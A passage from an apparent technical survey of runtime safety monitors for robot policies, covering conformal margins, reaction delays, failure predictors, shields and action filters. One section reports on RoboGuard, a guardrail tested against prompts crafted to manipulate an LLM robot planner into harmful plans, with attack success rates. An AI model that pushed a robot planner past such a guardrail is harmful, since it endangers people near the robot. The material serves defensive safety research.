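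The calibration covers all these rules at once. For each calibration run, Hoxha and colleagues take the largest overestimate among the 70 values, after scaling them to be comparable. Conformal prediction turns these largest overestimates into a margin, which the monitor subtracts from every new estimate. Because "and" takes a minimum and "or" takes a maximum, lowering the inputs can never raise the result. If all 70 lower bounds are correct, the bound for every rule in the family is therefore correct too. The monitor can also reuse the stored calibration errors to compute a smaller margin based only on the statements in one rule, as in the published results, but the guarantee then covers only that rule.

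The alternative is a *rolling* monitor, whose network estimates only the seven current predicate values. The monitor stores these values and calculates the temporal part of the rule from them. The network's task is easier to learn, and the monitor works for any rule over those predicates within the time limit. But the margin has to cover the worst error anywhere in the window, so it tends to grow as the window gets longer.

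Hoxha and colleagues compared the two on a simulated robot crossing a path used by pedestrians, and on driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They used 1,000 calibration runs for the first and 1,066 for the second, with a target of 90% coverage. For the rule that the way ahead has stayed clear, the margins were as follows (smaller is better):

| Steps to look back | Pedestrians, semantic basis | Pedestrians, rolling | Waymo, semantic basis | Waymo, rolling |
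|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 1.91 | 2.94 |

A small margin lets the monitor confirm safety more often. At 16 steps in the pedestrian test, the semantic-basis monitor certified 87% of moments as safe and the rolling monitor 60%, although the rule held almost all the time. The test used real traffic from the Waymo dataset but rendered it as 64-by-64-pixel overhead drawings, so it left out much of the difficulty of finding objects in camera images.

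These margins give a guarantee for one randomly chosen moment in a run, so a monitor can meet it and still miss many violations. One of the Waymo rules held 96% of the time. The semantic-basis monitor certified as safe 32% of the moments that broke this rule, compared with 10% for the rolling monitor. Both results are consistent with the 90% target because violations were rare. The semantic-basis monitor's false certificates made up only about 1.3% of all moments.

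Hoxha and colleagues also calculated a stricter guarantee that covers every moment of a run at once, which is closer to what a safety monitor needs. For four steps on Waymo, it raised the semantic-basis monitor's margin from 0.82 to 6.36 and lowered the share of moments certified as safe from 97% to 64%. The rolling monitor's margin rose from 1.64 to 4.27, and its share fell from 91% to 75%. With these larger margins, neither monitor wrongly certified a violation of any tested rule.

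Both monitors bound the robustness of what has already happened and do not forecast what comes next. Neither was tested on a robot handling objects. In a kitchen, someone would have to record the true contacts in each calibration run, perhaps with extra cameras or sensors on the dishes.

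## Warning in time: delays and the prediction of violations

A robot keeps moving while its monitor computes a verdict and for a short time after the alarm. This delay matters more when harm develops quickly. A gripper reaching for a clean bowl may touch it within two seconds, while a burner may take several minutes to set a nearby towel alight.

### From hazard to standstill

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second toward something it must not touch. The table adds up the delays between the hazard becoming visible and the arm stopping. The time for rule evaluation is based on twenty rules at half a millisecond each, the speed of RTAMT's slowest configuration. The time for the remaining chunk is based on a robot that has just started one of GR00T N1's action chunks. The other values are illustrative.

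| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: waiting for the next camera frame and transferring it | 100 ms | 5 cm |
| Predicate inference | 60 ms | 3 cm |
| Rule evaluation | 10 ms | 0.5 cm |
| Remaining action chunk | 130 ms | 6.5 cm |
| *Total before braking* | *300 ms* | *15 cm* |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 250 ms | 6 cm |
| *Total* | *550 ms* | *21 cm* |

The hazard therefore has to become visible while the arm is still at least 21 centimetres away. The distance the arm covers before braking grows in proportion to its speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 1 metre per second, these distances are 30 and 25 centimetres, so the hazard has to be visible from at least 55 centimetres away.

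The largest delay before braking is the time the robot takes to execute the queued actions from its current action chunk, which varies between robots. As Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, a robot may execute only the first few actions of a chunk before the policy computes a new one. A robot that executes 16 actions at ten a second is committed to them for 1.6 seconds, and at half a metre per second it travels 80 centimetres in that time. An engineer can avoid this delay by sending the stop command straight to the motor controller, which then discards the queued actions.

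Filtering out sensor errors adds more delay. If the monitor waits two more frames to confirm a contact, the arm travels another 5 centimetres at 20 frames a second. The monitor in *SafeManip* ignores forbidden contact for the first 20 frames, during which this arm would travel half a metre. That delay is acceptable in a benchmark that only scores runs, but too long for a monitor that has to stop the arm.

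These delays matter little for a hot stove. If a burner has to be off within 120 seconds and the monitor takes 15 seconds to respond, the engineer can set the monitor's limit to 105 seconds. Under the raw-meat rule, the robot has about two seconds to keep the gripper off the bowl but several minutes to keep anyone from eating from it.

### Measured delays

Published delays differ by a factor of about a million. SafeContract (Gupta, 2026, *How VLAs Fail Differently*) checks a policy's output against limits on position and speed. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, previously called Pro2Guard, that estimates the chance of a future violation. At the slow end, Agia and colleagues sent videos of a robot to GPT-4o and asked whether the robot was failing.

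| System | Measured delay | What the measurement covers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeContract | Under 0.013 ms | Checking one policy output |
| RTAMT | About 0.5 ms | Evaluating a temporal-logic rule on one reading |
| ProbGuard, household tasks, stored results | 5 to 28 ms | Looking up the risk, with up to 16 states |
| ProbGuard, driving | About 100 ms | One risk estimate |
| ProbGuard, household tasks, no stored results | 430 ms | Calculating the risk from scratch |
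| *RoboSafe* | 150 ms, against 130 ms without a guard | "Verification and action execution" |
| GPT-4o judging a video | 14 s on average | One answer |

The fastest systems start from facts that are already available. In its household tests, ProbGuard takes 0.07 milliseconds to turn a simulator observation into predicates. A physical robot would need a vision network for this step. GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to turn images into a chunk of actions, which roughly indicates the delay for a detector of similar size. A monitor that reads the policy's own activations avoids running a second vision network, but it gets new values only when the policy computes a new chunk.

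The *RoboSafe* figure is difficult to interpret because Wang and colleagues define it as the combined time for verification and action execution, but do not make clear whether verification includes the guardrail's calls to its own model. Before each action, that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the visible objects, reasons about the risk and writes the checks as code. These steps together are unlikely to fit into the extra 20 milliseconds.

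The results for the other systems also suggest that the measurement leaves out model inference. The unguarded agent plans with GPT-4o, yet it takes only 0.13 seconds. ThinkSafe has a model judge every action, yet its 0.15 seconds is less than the 0.23 seconds for AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules. The measurement probably covers only running the finished checks and carrying out the action in the simulator, so 0.15 seconds is not a reliable estimate of the guardrail's reaction time.

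In the 14 seconds GPT-4o takes to answer, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 7 metres. Newer models may be faster, but even with a one-second answer the arm would move half a metre. Agia and colleagues therefore use the model only for problems that don't need an urgent response, such as a robot that has stopped making progress.

### Forecasting the robustness of a run

A monitor can make up for its delays by predicting the robot's behavior. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish *retrospective* monitors, which use only past measurements, from *predictive* monitors, which also forecast what the robot will do next.

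One approach is to forecast the measurements themselves. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to continue a partial trajectory. Their monitor joins the forecast to the measurements so far and computes the robustness of the combined trajectory. To allow for forecasting errors, it subtracts a margin from this value. Conformal prediction sets the margin using calibration runs, each scored by its predicted robustness minus its true robustness.

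Suppose an unwashed gripper must stay more than 2 centimetres from a clean bowl. If the closest distance forecast for the next second is 9 centimetres, the predicted robustness is 7. With a margin of 4 centimetres for 95% coverage, the lower bound is 3, and the monitor can certify the movement as safe. If the forecast distance were 5 centimetres, the bound would be −1, and the monitor couldn't rule out a violation with the chosen confidence, even though the forecast itself keeps the gripper far enough from the bowl.

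This is the *direct* method. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an *indirect* method, which puts an error margin around each forecast state and computes the worst robustness within those margins. It is more conservative, but it shows which part of the rule is at risk and when.

The indirect method also needs far more data. For 95% coverage over 200 future steps, it divides the 5% error allowance by 200, leaving 0.025% for each step. A finite margin then requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, remove this extra requirement by giving each run a single score, its largest scaled error over all future steps.

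Lindemann and colleagues tested their methods in two simulations. In the first, an F-16 aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The direct method's margin covered the error in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the 95% target, and neither method certified a run that broke the rule. In the second, two controllers, one trained by imitation, each steered a car through a long bend. The direct method wrongly certified one of the imitation controller's 100 runs and none of the other controller's. The same forecasting network worked for two lane-position rules because it predicts the car's movement rather than whether the car will satisfy a particular rule.

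This guarantee covers only a single check at a time fixed in advance. The first of Hoxha and colleagues' guarantees is also limited to a single check. A monitor that repeats the check 20 times a second would need a wider margin, calibrated on the worst error over the whole run.

For a sequence rule, the monitor only has to forecast the steps that haven't happened yet. If the automaton has already recorded that the gripper is contaminated, the monitor needs to predict only whether the gripper will reach a clean dish soon. The policy's current action chunk provides part of that forecast, since it contains the next planned movements. But a GR00T N1 chunk covers at most 0.13 seconds, less than the 0.55 seconds the arm needs to stop in the example above.

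### What fails when the setting or the policy changes

The margin is valid only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues show that a small change can violate this assumption. They simulated a robot arm that shows a box to a human inspector, slowing down near the person, and then puts the box down. For the test runs, they moved the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions.

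They measure the change by its *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new settings. In one test with the arm, they estimated it at 0.051. An error margin that covers 85.1% of runs in the old setting is then certain to cover at least 80% in the new one, so calibration for 80% coverage should target 85.1%, plus a small correction for the limited number of runs.

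By this measure, a one-centimetre shift in where the box starts is enough to rule out a 95% guarantee with this method. A 95% target allows a 5% error, but the shift alone could account for 5.1%, so no finite margin is enough. More calibration runs from the old setting wouldn't help.

The user must also know an upper limit on the change in advance. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs in each setting to validate their method, and they suggest treating it as a tuning parameter in practice. Someone with hundreds of runs from the new kitchen could recalibrate on them instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, need only a limited set of new runs. They estimate how much more or less likely each kind of trajectory is in the new setting and weight the calibration runs accordingly.

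A new policy can make both the forecasting network and the margin outdated, even in the same kitchen. The monitor's own interventions can also do this. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case robustness triggers a safety override. Once the override takes control, the robot no longer moves as it did in calibration runs without an override.

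### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

ProbGuard estimates how likely the robot is to end up in an unsafe state, rather than forecasting its exact path. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. The rule is that it must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

The method reduces each moment to a few predicates, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen", and treats each combination of their values as a state. It then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The method adds one to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero. The result is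 a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose the burner is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At each step, it turns the burner off with probability 20%, leaves with probability 5%, and otherwise stays. If it leaves, there is a 40% chance that it stays away too long and a 60% chance that it returns in time. Let *u* be the chance of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen, and *w* the chance once the robot has left:

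u = 0.75u + 0.05w
w = 0.4 + 0.6u

The solution is u ≈ 9% and w ≈ 45%. If the monitor intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below 90%, it does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and raises the alarm when the robot leaves. A monitor that detects only completed violations would raise the alarm ten minutes later.

For rules with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues combine the Markov chain with an automaton that counts down the remaining steps. They used this for traffic rules in Apollo, a self-driving system, running in simulation. One rule requires the car to stop within ten seconds of seeing a yellow light ahead near a stop line. Across seven scenarios, the monitor gave these warnings:

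| Alarm when the chance of staying safe falls below | Average warning time, by scenario | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that flagged every safe run, so it is little evidence of how well the monitor predicts violations. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven average warnings were shorter than a second. Each estimate takes about 0.1 seconds, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest making one every 0.5 to 1 seconds. These delays could use up most or all of such a short warning.

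In simulated household tasks, they tested the monitor on an agent that plans with GPT-4o mini:

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent's language model | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents almost all unsafe outcomes, but it also prevents most tasks from being completed. Adding a warning to the prompt allows far more tasks to be completed, but it relies on the language model to act on the warning. A VLA that outputs motor commands may not be able to act on a written warning.

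The probabilities are uncertain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, but their formal accuracy guarantee requires at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks. The guarantee also assumes the chosen states contain everything relevant. If the states leave out whether the gripper has touched raw meat, the model assigns the same risk to a contaminated gripper and a clean one. Adding the state of the raw-meat automaton would fix this, but someone has to know to include it.

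ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and doesn't update it while the robot works, so a change of policy makes its estimates wrong without any visible sign. If a retrained robot leaves the kitchen with probability 15% per step instead of 5%, and stays correspondingly less often, the true risk in the kitchen rises to 23%. The monitor still reports 9% and raises no alarm there.

### Failure detectors that need no written rules

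Other monitors look for signs that a policy is failing, without using formal rules. Agia and colleagues' Sentinel, which is unrelated to the temporal-logic benchmark SENTINEL, combines two such monitors.

Sentinel's faster detector compares successive action chunks. If a policy plans 16 actions and executes eight, the next chunk replans the remaining eight. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right produces conflicting chunks. Sentinel samples many possible chunks each time, measures how much successive sets differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The slower detector, a vision-language model that checks video, can catch a robot that consistently does the wrong thing.

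On a real robot pushing a chair, Agia and colleagues tested ten failed and ten successful runs:

| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk comparison | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The alarm times count from the start of the run, so they aren't reaction times. GPT-4o's average alarm came earlier than its average response time of 14 seconds would allow, so these times probably leave out the wait for its answer. The chunk comparison used only ten calibration runs, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

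Gupta looked for warning signs in the motor commands alone, using three learned policies in simulation. The results below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Policy | Changes of direction | Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | Speed-limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
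| VQ-BeT | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| ACT | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Frequent changes of direction were the best sign of failure for all three, while speeding was a poor one. Gupta concludes that designers shouldn't rely on speed checks to detect failure, though a speed limit can make a collision less harmful. The scores summarise whole runs, so they don't show how early an alarm could come.

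Another group of detectors uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Their best probe separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps in failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the camera image instead, its AUROC dropped to 0.689.

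Even the higher score didn't produce a usable alarm. With unaltered images, the probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per episode, although they covered only 2.6% of the steps. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold on those same episodes, so new episodes could produce more warnings. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA also fails in many episodes with unaltered images. But an operator would still be interrupted several times in a typical run. The high AUROC is also weak evidence of prediction, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

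Newer probes may do better on unfamiliar tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a probe with limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of test runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. *Progress Probes $P^2$* reports that a simple linear probe separates success from failure about as well as more complex detectors and runs much faster. Asking a vision-language model about every frame is an alternative that takes more computation. In the version that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests, a run counts as a failure if the model flags any single step, so one wrong answer is enough to cause a false alarm.

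These detectors are useful for faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but they are poorly suited to harm that comes only from the order of actions because, like Ahmed and colleagues' alarm, they count a run that serves dinner in a contaminated bowl as a success. If such runs are used to set Sentinel's threshold, they become part of its baseline for normal behavior.

Training a probe on rule violations instead would not be enough for most current VLAs. Their input covers only the present moment, so their activations can be identical whether the gripper is clean or contaminated. The probe would also need a record of earlier events.

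## Acting on an alarm: shields, action filters and replanning

A warning helps only if it changes what the robot does. In computer security, the traditional response is to halt a program that is about to break a rule. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposes a shield for hardware that can't halt, such as a traffic-light controller, which has to output some combination of lights at every step. The shield sits between the controller and the lights. It passes on each acceptable output and immediately replaces any other, without knowing what comes next.

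One of the traffic rules requires both lights to be red before green can pass between the highway and the farm road. After correcting an output, the shield has no way to determine which permitted output the controller should have given, so it tracks every possibility until later outputs narrow them down. It may depart from the controller's output for only a fixed number of steps. If another violation occurs in that period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's.

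### Building a shield for a small kitchen

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. The method combines the rule's automaton with a simplified model of the world, which lists what can happen after each action, to form a game. The robot chooses actions, and the environment chooses among those outcomes. The robot wins if it never breaks the rule.

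Take a kitchen with two places, a counter with a sink and a cramped dish rack. When the robot leaves the rack, its gripper may brush against a clean dish. Combining the two places with the states of the raw-meat automaton gives five game states, with all violations counted as one:

| State | Actions and possible results | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Counter, Clear | Handle chicken → Counter, Exposed; wash → Counter, Clear; go to rack → Rack, Clear | All three |
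| Counter, Exposed | Handle chicken → Counter, Exposed; wash → Counter, Clear; go to rack → Rack, Exposed | Handle chicken, wash |
| Rack, Clear | Pick up dish → Rack, Clear; go back → Counter, Clear | Both |
| Rack, Exposed | Pick up dish → Violated; go back → Counter, Exposed or Violated | The shield never lets the robot get here |
| Violated | None | None |

To solve the game, a program starts with every state except Violated and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set. It first deletes "Rack, Exposed", because picking up a dish breaks the rule and going back might break it. The program then checks the other states again. From "Counter, Exposed", going to the rack now leads to a deleted state, but the robot can still wash or handle more chicken, so this state stays. No other state is deleted, and the three that remain are the *winning region*.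 The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot in this region.

The shield therefore blocks only one action, going to the rack with an unwashed gripper. A monitor would still report "not enough information yet" at the rack, because the robot might return without touching anything. The shield must also rule out the possibility that the robot does touch something, so it has to act one move earlier.

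A shield sometimes has to act well before a violation would occur. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve lets up to two litres a second into a 100-litre tank and, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

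The shield's guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows. If someone leaves a clean bowl on the counter, the kitchen shield offers no protection, because its model has dishes only at the rack. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the robot automatically wins the game once the world does something the model excludes, so the shield allows every action afterwards. They acknowledge that the method's main drawback is needing an approximate model, but argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation.

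A shield also doesn't guarantee that the robot can finish its task. The RoboCasa simulator has no washing action, so this shield would keep an exposed robot at the counter forever.

### Before or after the policy chooses

A shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden choice. Replacing the choice works even with a trained policy that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank several actions, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked allowed action instead of an arbitrary replacement.

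With most VLAs, replacing the action could leave the robot stuck. A policy that computes each action chunk only from its current inputs may keep proposing the trip to the rack, and the shield will keep blocking it. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the learner the shield's state during training, but a VLA that is already trained has no input for it.

The kitchen shield treats a slight chance of brushing a dish like a certainty. A *probabilistic shield* instead blocks an action if its risk exceeds a chosen threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python tool that builds such shields. In TempestPy, an action's risk is the chance of an eventual violation if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

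If the gripper brushes a dish on 10% of trips back from the rack, going there unwashed carries a 10% risk of contaminating a dish. A shield with a 5% threshold blocks the trip, and one with a 20% threshold allows it. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, so a robot that makes ten such trips has a 65% chance of contaminating at least one dish, even though each trip is within the 20% threshold. An operator who wants to limit the risk over a whole day has to add up the risk already taken.

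When no action is safe enough, a probabilistic shield allows only the least risky one. If the robot reaches the rack with an unwashed gripper, the shield sends it back, which carries a 10% risk, instead of letting it pick up a dish.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields on agents learning to cross small grids. On a slippery path beside lava, shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell in. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal but fell in throughout training. In a grid with a patrolling opponent, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Each result is an average of only five training runs.

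### Why a VLA doesn't fit this construction

Both kinds of shield depend on listing every state and every action, but a VLA outputs continuous motor values. Suppose it outputs seven values at each of the 16 steps in a chunk. Even with only ten levels per value, that would allow ten million actions per step and 10¹¹² chunks. The number of states grows the same way. Ten objects that can each be in a hundred places have 10²⁰ arrangements, before counting the robot's joint positions. There is also no reliable model of how wet chicken slides or sauce splashes, so a program can't list the possible outcomes.

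Leaving out everything the rule doesn't mention makes the model much smaller, which is why the kitchen model needs only five states. But then another program has to recognise from a stream of motor commands that the robot is about to go to the rack. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem in a video game test by reading the shield's inputs from the simulator. With TempestPy, the user has to write the function that converts observations into model states, and the tool still works only for small state spaces.

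### Handing over to a backup controller

One alternative is to check only the commands the policy proposes. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) pair the main controller with a *backup controller*, a simpler program that can follow the rule indefinitely if it starts in one of a known set of situations. At each step, the system simulates the main controller's next several commands and runs the rule's automaton on the predicted result.

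If the commands lead back to a situation the backup can handle, without breaking the rule on the way, the robot executes the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise it rejects the proposal and executes the commands stored at the previous step, which it has already checked. The backup controller then takes over permanently, although Abate and colleagues note that a designer could return control to the main controller.

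They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with a human driver as the main controller. The rule, borrowed from the film *Back to the Future*, required the car to be travelling faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a clock tower. The backup controller could keep this rule by braking to a stop before the tower. In the published run, the driver first accelerated properly, which took the car past the point where it could still stop in time, so braking would no longer have kept the rule. The driver then gave commands that might have made the car pass too slowly. The system ignored them and continued with the stored commands, and the car passed the tower fast enough.

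The formula for this rule uses the ordinary until, so a car that stops before the tower never satisfies it. The guarantee therefore covers only the weak-until version, which forbids the car from passing the tower slowly but doesn't require it to pass the tower at all.

A VLA partly suits this scheme because an action chunk is already a list of upcoming commands. For the raw-meat rule, the backup could hold the arm still. The system would then only need to predict whether the arm can stop before reaching the dish, which requires a model of the arm but not of the chicken. The method becomes harder to use when the backup has to do more than stop.

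### Changing which action the policy takes

Robot foundation models, which are large pretrained policies, sometimes choose from a short list of movements by assigning each one a probability at each step. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, adjust these probabilities to enforce STL rules without retraining the model. For each movement, their method simulates taking it and then following a second policy designed only to satisfy the rule. If the simulated run breaks the rule, the method sets that movement's probability to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

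For example, a robot that has to reach its charger by a deadline might assign a 60% probability to moving ahead, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right. If moving ahead would take it too far away to get back in time, the probabilities become 0%, 75% and 25%. Yüksel and Aksaray show that this is the smallest change that meets the requirement, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. An earlier method, SafeDec, predicts only one step ahead, so it can enforce a ban on entering a room but not a deadline for reaching a charger.

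They tested three navigation models in a simulated house. The instruction was to find a laptop, and the rule required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Each configuration had 200 runs, and Yüksel and Aksaray trained the rule-following policy in two ways, called Funnel and TGPO:

| Model | Laptop found, no rule enforced | Laptop found, Funnel | Laptop found, TGPO |
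|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Every run satisfied the rule with either version, and none did without enforcement. Yüksel and Aksaray's proof predicts this when the robot moves exactly as the method's internal simulation assumes, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a physical robot. The rule also let the robot visit the regions in any order. They did demonstrate a rule that required the robot to check the stove before docking at its charger, but they report no success rate for it.

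SPOC, the only one of the three models trained purely by imitation, lost the most performance. Policies trained this way tend to struggle in situations their demonstrations didn't cover, and changing an action can put them in one. The same could happen to VLAs, since most also learn from demonstrations.

The method tests every movement on the list, which is impossible for continuous motor commands. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* gets around this by having the policy propose several action chunks and choosing among them. A second network, trained on the same demonstrations, predicts which predicates will hold after the next change of any predicate. The rule's automaton turns this prediction into probabilities for its next state. Each state has a value between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the state is to completing the instruction and zero if completion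 has become impossible. A chunk's score is its expected value:

U(A) = Σ P(q′) v(q′)

Here A is the chunk, q′ is a possible next state of the automaton, P(q′) is its probability and v(q′) is its value.

Suppose the raw-meat rule applies and an exposed robot has been told to wash and then fetch a bowl. Washing would lead to a state worth 0.9, and touching a clean dish would lead to a state worth 0. A chunk with an 80% chance of washing and a 20% chance of touching a dish scores 0.72. A chunk with a 30% chance of washing and a 70% chance of touching a dish scores 0.27, so the robot executes the first chunk.

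In CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a drawer, a sliding door and switches, the method completed multi-step instructions in 94.3% of runs, averaged over six kinds of instruction. An optional step adjusts the chosen chunk to satisfy an additional constraint, such as keeping the gripper open. Across three such constraints, this step raised the share of runs that both completed the task and met the constraint from 14% to 92.7%.

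These results show that an automaton can steer a policy with continuous actions through a sequence, but the method gives no guarantee. It looks only one event ahead, and it always executes the highest-scoring chunk, even if all the candidates are dangerous. In the example, the chosen chunk still has a 20% chance of contaminating a dish. A safety monitor would also need a minimum score, so that the robot executes no chunk if every candidate scores below it.

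### Filters that limit each movement

Barrier filters can handle continuous commands directly. An engineer defines a safety margin, such as the distance between the gripper and a person's hand, and the filter makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. If the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step, a gripper 10 centimetres away can come no closer than 8 centimetres at the next step and 6.4 at the one after. The gripper can slow down smoothly, and the distance never reaches zero. AEGIS applies this kind of filter to VLAs.

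Such a filter has no memory, so it can't distinguish a washed gripper from a contaminated one. Abate and colleagues likewise note that barrier methods in general suit rules about staying in or reaching a region, but not rules about the order of actions. Researchers have since built barrier functions for some STL rules, though Yüksel and Aksaray note that these need careful manual design for each class of rule and usually assume a particular form of robot dynamics.

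For the raw-meat rule, a simpler solution is to combine the filter with the automaton. The filter keeps the gripper at least a few centimetres from clean dishes while the automaton is in Exposed, and lifts this restriction when the automaton returns to Clear. The filter still relies on the estimated distance to the dishes, so errors in that estimate affect it.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

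When a robot plans with a language model, a safety check can intervene earlier. The model writes out a list of named actions, and a program can check the whole list before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail of this kind, RoboGuard, designed to protect against people who try to manipulate the planner into doing harm.

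The designer gives RoboGuard general rules in plain language, such as not harming anyone, and a description of what the robot can do. While the robot works, a separate language model uses these rules and a map of the surroundings to write temporal-logic rules that fit the situation. If the map shows a person in a corridor, for instance, the new rules might forbid the robot from driving there. The language model never receives the user's instructions, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly.

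A program then converts the rules into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may follow the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard rejects the plan and falls back on the safety rules alone.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as entering a hazardous area or blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Both the planner and the protected model were versions of GPT-4o. Some attacks used prompts prepared in advance, and others adapted to the guardrail's responses:

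| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe plans executed, plain requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans executed, strongest prepared attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe plans executed, attacker can see the guardrail's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

On a wheeled robot, the strongest prepared attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without the guardrail and in none with it. With so few attempts, this result is still consistent with the guardrail failing up to about 8% of the time.

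In one set of tests, removing the protected model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans executed from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always enforces the temporal-logic rules it generates. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards for which the protected model wrote no rule or the wrong one. They trace the remaining failures to such cases. Some of the missing rules were complex ones, including temporal rules, so the guardrail may be weakest on the rules needed to catch harm that arises only from the sequence of actions. Others were missing because the model misjudged the situation, for example by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. The guarantee also depends on an accurate map.

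The tests provide little evidence about harm that arises only from the order of actions, because most of the behaviours tested are dangerous whatever the robot did before. The published algorithm also resets the automaton to its initial state for every plan, so it would miss the contamination if the robot handled chicken under one plan and fetched a clean bowl under the next. A VLA would need a different check because it doesn't output a list of named actions.

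### Replanning after a violation

When a plan fails, a robot can send information about the failure back to its planner. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, to turn an instruction into STL rules and split them into subtasks. Rules that apply throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle, stay active in every subtask. A conventional motion controller carries out each subtask while a monitor calculates the robustness of that subtask's rules. If a safety margin falls below a threshold or a deadline passes, the monitor calls the planner again with recent camera images, robot states and robustness values.

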